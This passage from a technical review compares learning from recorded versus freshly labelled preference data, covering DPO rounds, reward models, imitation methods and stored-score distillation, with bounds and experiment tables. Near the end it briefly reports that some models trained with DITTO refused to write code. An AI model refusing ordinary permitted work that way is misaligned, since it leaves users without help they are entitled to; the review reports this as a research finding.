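### The bounds for recorded and fresh comparisons

The theorem uses the worst C for any policy within a distance R of the target, where R limits how far the starting policy's parameters can be from the target's. Let ε be the error that the developer will accept in those parameters. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the number of comparisons needed is

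recorded answers from the starting policy: at least C / ε²

fresh answers in every round: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R / ε).

The bound for recorded answers applies to every method that uses only comparisons of those answers, but it is a worst case. The proof uses a starting policy that nearly always gives one answer and a target that gives many answers about equally often. The bound for fresh answers is a guarantee for ordinary DPO repeated in rounds, with no special incentive to explore.

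Suppose C = 1,000. C can't exceed e^(2R), so R must be at least about 3.45, and 3.5 is a convenient value.

| Accepted error ε | Recorded comparisons | Fresh comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | about 3,600 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | about 122,500 | 82 |

At an error of 0.1, the logarithmic term, C × ln(35), is about 3,600, while R² / ε² is 1,225. At 0.01, R² / ε² is the larger term, and from then on both requirements grow equally fast as the error shrinks. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential. That is true of the extra data needed because of poor coverage, but the total reduction levels off at a factor of C / R², or about 82 here.

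These dataset sizes are not recommendations, because the full bound contains a constant of over 2,800 even with favourable settings, and it grows with the number of features. The theory also treats each answer as a single action. It assumes that the policy class contains the target and that the teacher's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the labels come from a flawed judge, the learner converges to the judge's preferences.

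Poor coverage slows even the live method at first, because the starting policy has to write the first round of answers. The method needs on the order of C comparisons before it begins to improve quickly. Kim and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage changes, later rounds can shrink as coverage improves. The size of the last round depends on the precision required. A developer would then use most labels at the beginning and the end.

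### Designing part of the dataset in advance

The dependence on C arises because the starting policy rarely writes the most useful answers. Kim and colleagues remove it with a two-round method that chooses half the comparisons deliberately:

1. Before training, calculate which prompts and answers would leave the least uncertainty about any answer's reward. This is an *optimal design*, a standard idea in statistics for planning experiments.
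2. Draw half the first batch from the starting policy and half from the design. Train with DPO on the teacher's choices.
3. Draw half the second batch from the new policy and half from the same design, then train again.

In the example with two answers, the design would show both equally often, even though the reference model almost never writes the good one. The designed half of the first batch makes the estimate reasonable for all answers, so the resulting policy covers the target well. That policy's answers then make the estimate more precise where precision matters for the target.

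With d features, each batch needs on the order of d × R² / ε² comparisons, whatever C is. For d = 10, R = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 12,000. (This guarantee measures error in a different way, weighted by how much the target's answers vary, so the number isn't directly comparable with those in the table.)

Only a quarter of the method's comparisons have to be live, because only those involve answers from the new learner. The developer can record the whole first batch and half of the second before training, since the starting policy and the design already exist.

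The difficulty is finding the right features. Kim and colleagues assume that the developer knows them and can calculate a design for every prompt. Someone also has to produce the chosen answers, including those the model would rarely write. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments test ordinary rounds of on-policy training, so they don't show whether the two-round design is practical.

### Do repeated rounds work in practice?

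Kim and colleagues trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on a summarising task, using labels from a larger reward model. In one version, the model wrote new summaries in each of five rounds and the reward model labelled them. The other version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the version with new summaries kept improving, while the version with recorded pairs stopped improving after its first pass and then got slightly worse.

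This result is less decisive than it appears, because the fresh version received labels for five times as many pairs. It shows that labelling new answers is better than reusing old ones, but not whether the fresh version would still have done better if the starting model had written five times as many pairs and the reward model had labelled them all in advance.

A second experiment, on general chat, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and again used a reward model as the teacher. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the learner's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are adjusted for length, since judges tend to favour long answers.

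| Training | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| DPO on fixed data, three passes | 41.3% |
| DPO on fresh answers, one round | 39.8% |
| DPO on fresh answers, two rounds | 43.2% |
| DPO on fresh answers, three rounds | 45.4% |

Fixed data gave more than two thirds of the total gain. Without the length adjustment, fresh answers led by only 2.4 points after three rounds. On standard benchmarks, the fresh version was slightly better at school mathematics, while the recorded version was slightly better at science questions and at avoiding common misconceptions.

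Fresh answers made a bigger difference when the learner trained on soft labels, which give the reward model's predicted probability of each answer winning instead of recording which one won. Three passes over fixed data gave a win rate of 36.5%, and three fresh rounds gave 44.0%. Learning from a reward model's scores can be faster in theory, because it removes the randomness of individual choices. Kim and colleagues prove that for a related class of methods the error can fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but no lower than the reward model's own error.

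More rounds can also do harm if each one uses the previous policy as its reference. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 made one answer 7.4 times as likely relative to another. Each further round multiplies this factor by 7.4, so after five rounds it is about 22,000. The learner ends up giving the highest-scoring answer almost every time, which the KL penalty was meant to prevent.

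Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward and updates the reference in every round. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted the reward already built into the policy, the win rate rose steadily to 44.1%. The differences are small, but they agree with the calculation. DPO in rounds avoids the problem by keeping the original model as the reference throughout.

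### When recorded pairs do as well or better

The clearest recent result against live labels comes from CROCO, a multilingual method. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks using pairs of its own answers, scored by an external reward model. When the pairs were recorded before training, the model's score rose by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and stayed there. When new answers were generated and scored throughout training, the model's score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting level and fluctuated more.

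Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop. Training changes the policy to raise its scores from the reward model, which then scores the changed answers, and this amplifies any errors in the scores. With recorded pairs, the reward model scores only answers from the starting policy, so training can't lead the policy to answers that expose new errors in the reward model.

This explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. To save computing time, the live version chose from 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 answers averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the recorded version probably had better preferred answers. The comparison also covers only one language and one live method, and Zhang and colleagues call it suggestive.

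Errors in the reward model can't be the whole explanation either, since Kim and colleagues also used external reward models and found that fresh answers helped. One difference is how far the learner moved. In their chat experiment, the win rate rose by 13 points, whereas neither Danish version changed its score by more than about 0.6. A learner that stays close to its starting policy keeps writing answers like the recorded ones, so fresh pairs have little to correct. The style tasks from 2019 may be another example, although the KL divergence there was far from negligible, at 6 to 10 nats. The teacher's wishes in those tasks were simple enough for the reward model to extrapolate correctly.

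Recorded data also differs in who wrote the answers. Zhao and colleagues distinguish *offline* data, which stays fixed during training, from *off-policy* data, which the current learner didn't write. Zhang and colleagues' Danish pairs were offline, but the learner had written them just before training, so they began as on-policy data and became off-policy only gradually. Many public preference datasets are off-policy from the start.

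To test whether it matters which model writes the answers, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with pairs written by a different, 3-billion-parameter model. Training on all seven languages together improved the learner's scores by an average of 0.4 points with its own pairs and 0.2 with the other model's. In Danish and Italian, the other model's pairs gave slightly better results. On these tasks, the source of the answers apparently mattered less than the paper's emphasis on on-policy data suggests.

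More rounds can also fail if the learner can't produce good answers to compare. This is perhaps what happened when Xu and colleagues repeated DPO on a model's own programs. The model may learn very little from a comparison of two failed programs, even if it wrote them recently.

A fresh label adds new information about the teacher if a person judges the new answer, but not if the label comes from a reward model trained on recorded comparisons. In that case, the new answer shows what the learner currently produces, but its label is still extrapolated from old judgements. HyPO uses new answers without labels, so it adds no information about their quality.

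### Using demonstrations to narrow the questions

When fresh human labels are worth having, a developer still wants to ask as few questions as possible. Demonstrations can help by ruling out policies that behave nothing like the teacher. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm called BRIDGE:

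1. Clone the demonstrations, and use them to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. Keep only the policies whose trajectories are similar enough to those of the cloned policy. The allowed difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.
3. From the remaining policies, choose the two whose comparison would resolve the most uncertainty about the teacher's preferences and the environment.
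4. Ask the teacher to compare a trajectory from each, update the estimates, and discard policies that can no longer be the best. Then return to step 3.

After T comparisons, the total regret is at most of the order of

√(T × log(1 + T / n)) + √(T / (n × g)),

where g is the smallest probability with which the demonstrator visits any state and action that it visits at all. Take T = 200 and g = 0.01. With ten demonstrations, the two terms add up to about 69. With 1,000 demonstrations, they add up to about 10.5. A small g makes the second term large, so the guarantee is weaker if a good demonstration includes rare but necessary actions.

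The bound falls to zero as n grows, but this depends on Macuglia and colleagues' strong assumption that the demonstrator is already optimal. Under that assumption, unlimited demonstrations would make cloning perfect, leaving nothing for the comparisons to improve. If the demonstrator has a bad habit, a tight limit may exclude every policy without that habit, and no comparison can restore those policies.

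The experiments used two small tasks with discrete actions and two simulated robots. Over 20 runs per task, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both cloning and preference learning without demonstrations. The result depended on how similar the policies had to be to the clone. A loose limit left too many policies to compare, while a very tight one could exclude the best policy. Performance also depended on how well the features used to describe trajectories matched the true reward, and these features have to be given to BRIDGE in advance.

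### Asking about what the learner does now

A question can reveal something about the teacher's preferences without helping the learner improve. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem. Many methods ask the teacher to compare the pair of clips on which their reward models disagree most. If the Pusher arm has already stopped knocking the cylinder off the table, comparing two clips in which it does so may improve the reward model's overall accuracy without changing the policy.

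Hu and colleagues instead ask the teacher mainly about the learner's recent behaviour and give it more weight during training. This makes the reward model more accurate in the states where the learner will use it next. AURORAE goes further and asks only when more than one action could still be the best in the current state.

Misalignment may also help explain why randomly chosen pairs worked better in the traffic task by Shin and colleagues. But the team selected pairs from a fixed set of recordings, so it couldn't have asked about the learner's latest behaviour.

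### Asking without running the learner

A learner can sometimes get fresh comparisons without acting in the real environment. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Offline-with-Action-Preferences, in which the teacher compares the recorded action in a recorded state with the action the current learner would choose there. Training lets the policy move further from the recording if the teacher prefers the learner's action, and pulls it back otherwise.

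For the Pusher arm, a developer could take a recorded position of the cylinder and ask the teacher whether a proposed push is better than the recorded one. The arm doesn't have to carry out the new push. The teacher's answers correct mistaken estimates for new actions, but only in states that the recording already contains. If the new push would send the cylinder to a position that isn't in the recording, the teacher hasn't been asked what to do there.

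*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method that learns a model of the environment from recorded transitions and uses it to simulate the learner's behaviour. The teacher then compares the simulated trajectories, which can include whole sequences that nobody recorded.

Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about how the environment will respond where the recording has little data, so it avoids plans that rely on guesses about physics. But it is optimistic about what the teacher might like, so it asks about behaviour that could turn out to be best. The teacher's answers can resolve uncertainty about preferences, but not about physics, such as where a real cylinder would roll. The number of questions needed still depends on how well the recorded transitions cover a good policy.

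Language models need no such simulator, so Sim-OPRL's saving mostly disappears for them, and the cost is in getting someone to judge the answers.

### Treating a correction as a comparison

When a person supervising a self-driving car takes the wheel, they show that they prefer their own action to the car's, so a developer can collect comparisons without asking separate questions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses each intervention to create several such comparisons.

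The PPL method shows the supervisor where the car would go over the next ten steps (one second) if it repeated its current action. If the forecast ends in a crash, the supervisor takes over. PPL assumes that the supervisor's action would also be better than the car's at each of the next L predicted states, and adds these comparisons to the data. The car then trains on them together with the supervisor's actual driving.

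The predicted states address distribution shift directly. An early correction keeps the car out of danger, so the recording would otherwise contain no data about the states the car would have reached without help.

Cai and colleagues tested PPL with real people in a driving simulator, then evaluated each trained policy on new roads without human help. PVP and Thrifty-DAgger, in the table below, are earlier methods that also learn from a human who takes control during training.

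| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver | | 95% |

The cloned policy learned from almost seven times as much human driving as PPL did but never finished a route. PPL's training took 12 minutes. The table includes only the steps on which a person drove, but the supervisor also has to watch the forecasts for the rest of the 10,000 training steps.

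The extra comparisons rest on an assumption that becomes less reliable further ahead. A sharp turn to the left may be right now and wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove that, if the preference loss uses a small enough weight, the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

√(training error + label error) + distribution shift.

A larger L covers more of the states the learner may visit, which reduces distribution shift, but it also increases label error. In the driving task, performance was best at L = 4 and declined at larger values.

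Cai and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a trained program to separate the effects of the comparisons and the demonstrations. The full method succeeded on 81% of routes, compared with 42% without the comparisons and 4% without cloning the supervisor's actions. Replacing the car's rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38%, so it mattered that the comparisons concerned mistakes the learner was about to make.

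PPL doesn't need a perfect simulator for its forecasts. It reached a 78% success rate using a simple formula for the car's motion, which treated all other traffic as stationary. But Cai and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and assumed that the supervisor always knows the right correction and carries it out accurately.

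## What can be done while the teacher stays offline?

Often nobody is available to judge the learner's new behaviour. The developer can still limit how far the learner strays from the recorded data, generate artificial comparisons, use a reward model to judge behaviour, or choose more carefully what to record and label. Each remedy substitutes an assumption for the teacher's judgement of unrecorded behaviour, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

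### Keeping the learner close to the data

In theory, a pessimistic learner checks every reward function that fits the data, as FREEHAND does. This is impractical for neural networks, so developers instead estimate uncertainty by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions are usually similar where there was plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so developers can use the size of the difference as a penalty.

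Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, apply this idea to a learned model of the environment. Their method, MILO, uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. It needs a few state–action pairs from the teacher and a large set of transitions from another policy, which may be much worse. It works as follows:

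1. Train several networks on the transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Set the penalty b(s, a) to the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions.
3. Let the learner practise inside the learned model, and find the cost function f that best separates its states and actions from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the sum of f and b, then return to step 3.

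Suppose one network predicts that a gentle push will leave the Pusher cylinder 0.10 metres from the goal, and another predicts 0.12. If only this distance counts, the penalty is the difference between the predictions, 0.02. For a hard sideways blow that nobody recorded, the predictions might be 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a penalty of 0.40.

Chang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

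8 × H² × average of min(σ, 1) + 2 × H × √(L / (2 × n)).

Here σ is an upper limit on the learned model's error for a given state and action, and the average is over the *teacher's* states and actions. n is the number of recorded teacher pairs, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of cost functions the algorithm can choose from.

With H = 100, L = 10 and n = 2,000, the second term is 10. It grows in proportion to H, whereas the standard bound for cloning grows with H². To bring the first term down to 10, the average σ would have to be 0.000125, so the guarantee requires an extremely accurate model, though only in the states the teacher visits.

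In experiments, MILO outperformed behaviour cloning on all five simulated robots and came close to the teacher on three. Cloning usually does well on these tasks with a single full demonstration, so the researchers made the problem harder by providing only a small set of scattered state–action pairs, such as 100 for a humanoid robot. MILO's advantage is therefore specific to very scarce demonstrations.

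The next table shows what happened when the other policy, which supplied the transitions, got worse. A score of 1 matches the teacher.

| Robot | Policy about half as good as the teacher | About a quarter as good | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Four-legged ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
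| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

(For the hopper, the first two policies were about 25% and 12% as good as the teacher.)

Recordings from the weaker policy hardly affected the ant's results but ruined the half-cheetah's, so a policy's score is only a rough guide to what its recordings cover. Pessimism can't make up for missing coverage, because if the recorded transitions don't include the teacher's way of moving, the penalty keeps the learner away from the behaviour it should copy.

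Pessimism can also apply to a learned reward. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models on comparisons and estimates Q, the reward-to-go, separately for each. Where these estimates differ most, the algorithm lowers the discount factor γ, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. If the next state is worth 10, it adds 9.9 to an action's value with γ = 0.99, but only 7 with γ = 0.7. With randomly chosen comparisons, this approach scored higher than a baseline without it on six of seven simulated robot-arm tasks.

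However, a lower discount factor is pessimistic only if future rewards are positive, as the analysis of OPRIDE assumes. In Pusher, every reward is a penalty. If the next state is worth −10, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.7 changes its contribution from −9.9 to −7, which makes the uncertain action look better. A developer would first have to make the rewards positive by adding a constant, which doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length.

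### Repairing the environment model takes live answers

A developer could try to fix the environment model's weak spots instead of keeping the learner away from them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses preferences to do this, but collects them live. In each round, the method simulates transitions from states where its networks disagree, asks a labeller which transition is more realistic, and updates the model.

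The labeller judges whether the physics is realistic, not whether the learner succeeds. If a simulated agent in a maze walks through a wall, someone judging success might prefer that behaviour because the agent reaches the exit sooner, but someone judging realism would reject it.

With 1,600 labels, the model's accuracy at predicting transitions in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. When the researchers spread the same number of questions evenly over the starting states, accuracy reached 93.2%. But a program that knew the true physics gave all the answers, and learning the physics from comparisons alone took around a million labels to match learning from 1,000 recorded transitions.

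RENEW therefore can't help a developer who has nobody to ask, but it might help one who has lost access to an expert and can still find people who recognise impossible movements.

### Inventing the teacher's answers

If the learner can act in a live environment, the developer can guess how the teacher would judge its behaviour. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, start from the assumption that recorded behaviour is better than whatever the current learner does. Their method, PbAIL, takes a recorded state–action pair x and a pair x′ from the learner's own experience, then trains the reward model as if the teacher had preferred x:

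loss = loss on the real comparisons − average of log σ(r(x) − r(x′)).

The learner trains on the updated rewards, and the next invented comparisons come from its new behaviour. If it finds a trick that the reward model overrates, such as spinning the arm, the trick soon loses many comparisons and the reward model scores it lower.

The Pusher task shows how badly a learner may need this correction. In the recordings, the arm is already pushing the cylinder, so the states are similar to each other. A new learner moves the arm all over the workspace, often far from the cylinder. The researchers took one 30-step clip from each of 50 recorded episodes and used a program to compare every pair, which gave 1,225 comparisons. A reward model trained only on these comparisons failed to rank the learner's early attempts correctly.

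The table gives the final scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a fully trained one. The weak recordings came from policies that scored about 0.2. Half of the mixed recordings came from those policies and half from policies that scored about 0.5.

| Pusher | Weak recordings | Mixed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the recorded episodes | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Learner trained with recorded comparisons only | −4.23 | −5.26 |
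| Learner trained with PbAIL | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Learner trained with the true reward | 0.93 | 0.93 |

A score of −5.26 corresponds to a total reward of about −260, compared with −59 for the random policy. A learner can do much worse than random by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Better recordings didn't solve the problem either, since they still contained nothing like the learner's early behaviour. With PbAIL, the reward model ranked the new behaviour well, and the learner did better than the recordings.

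### When the learner overtakes the recording

PbAIL invents comparisons that rank the recorded behaviour above the learner's. If PbAIL works, the learner eventually does better than the recordings, and these comparisons become wrong. A version of PbAIL that always treats them as correct scored 0.39 on the weak Pusher recordings, barely above the recordings' average of 0.37.

The full method therefore estimates a reliability, α, for each invented comparison. This is the probability that the invented label agrees with the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would generate from the true reward. The probability that x wins becomes

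α × σ(r(x) − r(x′)) + (1 − α) × σ(r(x′) − r(x)).

Suppose the learner's action is better and the reward model scores it 2 points above the recorded action, but the invented label favours the recorded one. If the label's weight α is 1, the loss is 2.13, and training will lower the better action's score. If α is 0.1, the loss is only 0.21, so the score can stay high.

A small network estimates α from the reward difference and from when the learner produced the behaviour, because later attempts are more likely to be good. Early in training, the algorithm pushes α towards 1, since a new learner is probably worse than the recording.

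However, the invented comparisons alone can't show that the learner has overtaken the recording. Swapping α for 1 − α and reversing the reward difference leaves the formula unchanged, so two explanations fit equally well: the recording is better and the label is reliable, or the learner is better and the label is unreliable. Only the real comparisons and the assumptions built into training can favour either explanation.

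The results with fewer real comparisons fit this argument. With 300 comparisons instead of 1,225, PbAIL's score on the weak recordings fell from 0.76 to 0.14 for the half-cheetah and from 0.58 to 0.15 for the walker. Pusher's score fell less, from 0.71 to 0.58.

PbAIL also did worse with labels from real people. The researchers compared it with CAIL, an earlier imitation method that uses preferences to decide how much weight to give each recording.

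| Recordings with human labels | Average of the recordings | Recorded comparisons only | PbAIL | CAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| Hopper, earlier training runs | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Walker, earlier training runs | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.44 |

PbAIL beat the learner that used only recorded comparisons on three of the four datasets, but it exceeded the average of the recordings on just one. CAIL exceeded that average on all four. Inventing comparisons seems better at preventing a collapse than at improving on good recordings. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend direct imitation when good demonstrations are easier to collect than preferences.

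### Ranking a person's writing above the model's

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, use the same assumption to teach a language model how a particular person writes. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten examples. It first trains the model briefly to copy them, then repeats two steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each example's prompt.
2. DPO trains the model to prefer the person's text to its own.

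With seven examples and ten answers to each prompt, one round produces 70 comparisons without the person judging any of them. Some training pairs also compare the person's text with answers from earlier rounds. Others compare a later model's answer with an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model has improved.

The researchers tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts by each. GPT-4 compared texts from two methods at a time and judged which was more like the writer's own. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, while ordinary training on the same examples won 65%. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote or edited four example emails and then compared new emails from five methods. DITTO won 72% of its comparisons and ordinary training won 60%. GPT-4 won 48% with the same examples in its prompt and 44% with instructions the participants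 had written.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of answers to test whether ordinary comparisons could replace the examples. When the original model had written the pairs, training on the labels didn't match DITTO with four examples, because the answers lacked the person's style. Even when the model had first trained on the examples, it would have needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO, though this test involved only one person.

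DITTO has no equivalent of PbAIL's reliability estimate, so it would continue to reject the model's answers even if they became better than the person's. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless prove that it can exceed the average reward of the examples. This is guaranteed if

J − E > β × (KL(π ‖ π*) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

E is the average reward of the examples, and J is the score of the best policy, π*, on the KL-regularised objective. The learner beats the examples if J − E is greater than β times the difference between the learner's KL divergence from π* and its KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose J − E is 0.3, β is 0.1, and the two divergences are 5 and 3 nats. The learner then beats the examples, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2. A developer can't check this condition, because π* and the true reward are unknown. If the examples are already the best possible, J can't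 exceed E and the learner can't beat them.

This matters less for personal writing, because someone who wants emails in their own voice would not want "better" text that sounds different. The same assumption would be more harmful if the examples came from a mediocre programmer and the developer wanted the best possible code. DITTO can also damage unrelated skills, since some models trained on a person's writing refused to write code.

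### A reward model as a stand-in teacher

A developer can also have a reward model judge the learner's new behaviour. The reward model's judgements add no information about the teacher beyond what the recorded comparisons contain, and the model may have lost some of that information. Yet this approach often works better than DPO, as it did in the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) suggests that judging behavior can be simpler to learn than producing it. In Pusher, a useful judge needs little more than the distance from the cylinder to the goal, while a policy has to turn 23 numbers into seven torques at every step.

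Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for judging and 10^100 possible policies. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit. Identifying the right rule therefore takes at least 10 comparisons, while identifying the right policy directly takes at least 333. If each rule has one best policy, a learner that identifies the rule first only has to consider 1,000 policies. Once it knows the rule, it can find the best policy by practising, which takes computing time but no more labels.

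DPO, by contrast, can also settle on policies that no simple rule would favour. Practice helps because it lets the learner use the assumption that the teacher's rule is simple, not because it creates information.

The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. For example, a teacher may prefer whichever summary is closest to one particular text. A reward model can then judge correctly only if it has learned that text, and a model that has learned the text could also generate it. Parameter counts are a poor guide to whether judging is easier than producing, because developers often build a language-model judge from a copy of the policy. The two can therefore be equally large even if the judge has to learn a much simpler rule.

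DITTO provides indirect evidence that fresh samples can help without new information from the teacher. In a test on the emails and blog posts, using the same examples from the person, its win rate was 70.1% when the model wrote new answers during training and 57.3% when it wrote them all at the start. But DITTO has no separate reward model, so this result doesn't test whether simpler judging explains the difference.

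A simple rule can still be wrong, like the bonus for speed in Reacher, and practice then makes the mistake worse.

### Choosing which recordings to label

Before training the final policy, a developer may still be able to ask the teacher about old recordings. Yang and colleagues designed OPRIDE for this situation, with only ten comparisons per task.

As Hu and colleagues pointed out, asking about clips on which reward models disagree can waste questions on behaviour that no longer matters to the policy. OPRIDE instead calculates a value function V for each reward model, which estimates the total reward a good policy could collect. For two value functions, i and j, it looks for the pair of trajectories A and B with the largest

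|(V_i(A) − V_j(A)) − (V_i(B) − V_j(B))|.

Suppose the first function gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, and the second gives them 4 and 7. The result is |(8 − 4) − (3 − 7)| = 8. The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, so the teacher's answer will count against one of them. Now suppose another pair of trajectories has values of 9 and 8 under the first function and 5 and 4 under the second. The functions give each trajectory different values, but the result is 0 because both put the first trajectory ahead by 1. Asking the teacher to compare this pair would not help to choose between the functions.

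The next table shows scores on four robot-arm tasks. All three versions used OPRIDE's pessimistic discount factor, so only the choice of pairs differed.

| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by disagreement | OPRIDE's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

Choosing better pairs made a large difference on the first two tasks but very little on the reaching task. The researchers also trained the learner with every reward set to zero, to check whether it needed the comparisons at all. On the sweeping task it scored only 29.0, so the comparisons clearly helped. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, close to the 59.1 it scored with OPRIDE's comparisons. The earlier method by Shin and colleagues, also with ten comparisons, scored only 10.6 on this task. A few badly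 chosen comparisons can therefore be worse than none, because they replace an uninformative reward with a misleading one.

OPRIDE needs a teacher to be available until the last of its ten questions is answered, because it updates its models after every answer and then picks the next pair. After that, the final policy trains without the teacher.

More labels also can't make up for poor recordings. The theoretical bound on the learner's loss is the sum of two parts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first is proportional to √(C / N), where N is the number of recorded transitions and C is a coverage coefficient, and the second is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons. If the parts are 0.3 and 0.4 after ten comparisons, raising the number to 40 reduces the second to about 0.2, but even unlimited comparisons would leave the first at 0.3. A developer who can still record new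 behaviour may therefore do better to add missing examples, as in the two-round design by Kim and colleagues.

### Storing the teacher's scores

When the teacher is another language model, a developer can collect much more from it before switching it off. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives its probability for each token the learner writes. Lightning OPD does this scoring before training begins. The learner's starting policy writes a fixed set of answers, the teacher scores every token once, and training then uses only the stored scores. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests and extends this method.

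These are numerical scores rather than comparisons. A human teacher couldn't supply a probability for every token, so this remedy works only when the teacher is a model.

Sun and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter model that had already trained on text from the teacher. The mathematics score is the percentage of competition problems solved. The search score measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones after it had looked up information over several turns. GPU-hours cover training but not the one-time step of storing the scores.

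| Method | Mathematics score | GPU-hours | Search score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.0 | | 45.2 | |
| Live teacher | 58.4 | 94.0 | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| Lightning OPD | 59.2 | 8.0 | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| DistOPD | 60.2 | 8.2 | 49.5 | 13.8 |

In mathematics, stored scores worked as well as a live teacher at less than a tenth of the training cost. In search, Lightning OPD left the model worse than it started. The same happened with a second teacher, on all five sets of search questions.

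Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that the stored scores leave out the teacher's probabilities for unrecorded tokens. Suppose the learner gives three possible tokens probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. If the recording contains only the first token, the learner can tell from the stored score that this token's probability should fall to 50%, but not that the second token's should rise to 45%. A learner that ends up at 50%, 25% and 25% matches the stored score exactly, but it is less decisive than before and still far from the teacher. With a live teacher, the learner would sometimes write the second token and get the teacher's score for it too.

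This problem was more serious in search because the teacher disagreed more with the starting policy. The teacher's log-probability was more than 0.4 nats below the starting policy's for 27% of the recorded tokens in search, compared with 13% in mathematics. After training with Lightning OPD, the model's choices were more evenly spread, as the theory allows, but the theory doesn't prove that this caused the lower scores.

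Sun and colleagues' method, DistOPD, stores the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected points, along with the combined probability of all other tokens. Its target for the learner lies between the starting policy and the teacher. With equal weight on both, the target in the example would be about 69%, 23% and 8%, which indicates which alternative the learner should favour. The stored data took up at most 4.2 times as much space as Lightning OPD's and stayed below 8 GiB.

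DistOPD adds information about other tokens, but only at points in the text that the starting policy wrote. As the learner changes, it writes different text, and the stored scores describe less and less of what it now does. The guarantee for Lightning OPD limits the difference between an update with stored scores and one with a live teacher. This limit is proportional to √D, where D measures how far the distribution of the learner's complete answers has moved from the starting policy's. Sun and colleagues show that

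D ≥ exp(sum of the per-token KL divergences) − 1,

where the sum is averaged over the learner's answers. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, √D is at least 1.3 for an answer of 100 tokens and at least 148 for one of 1,000. The actual updates may still be similar, but for long answers the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful.

A developer can reuse the stored scores for any number of training runs from the same starting policy. Updating the scores requires the current learner to write new answers and the teacher to come back online to score them.
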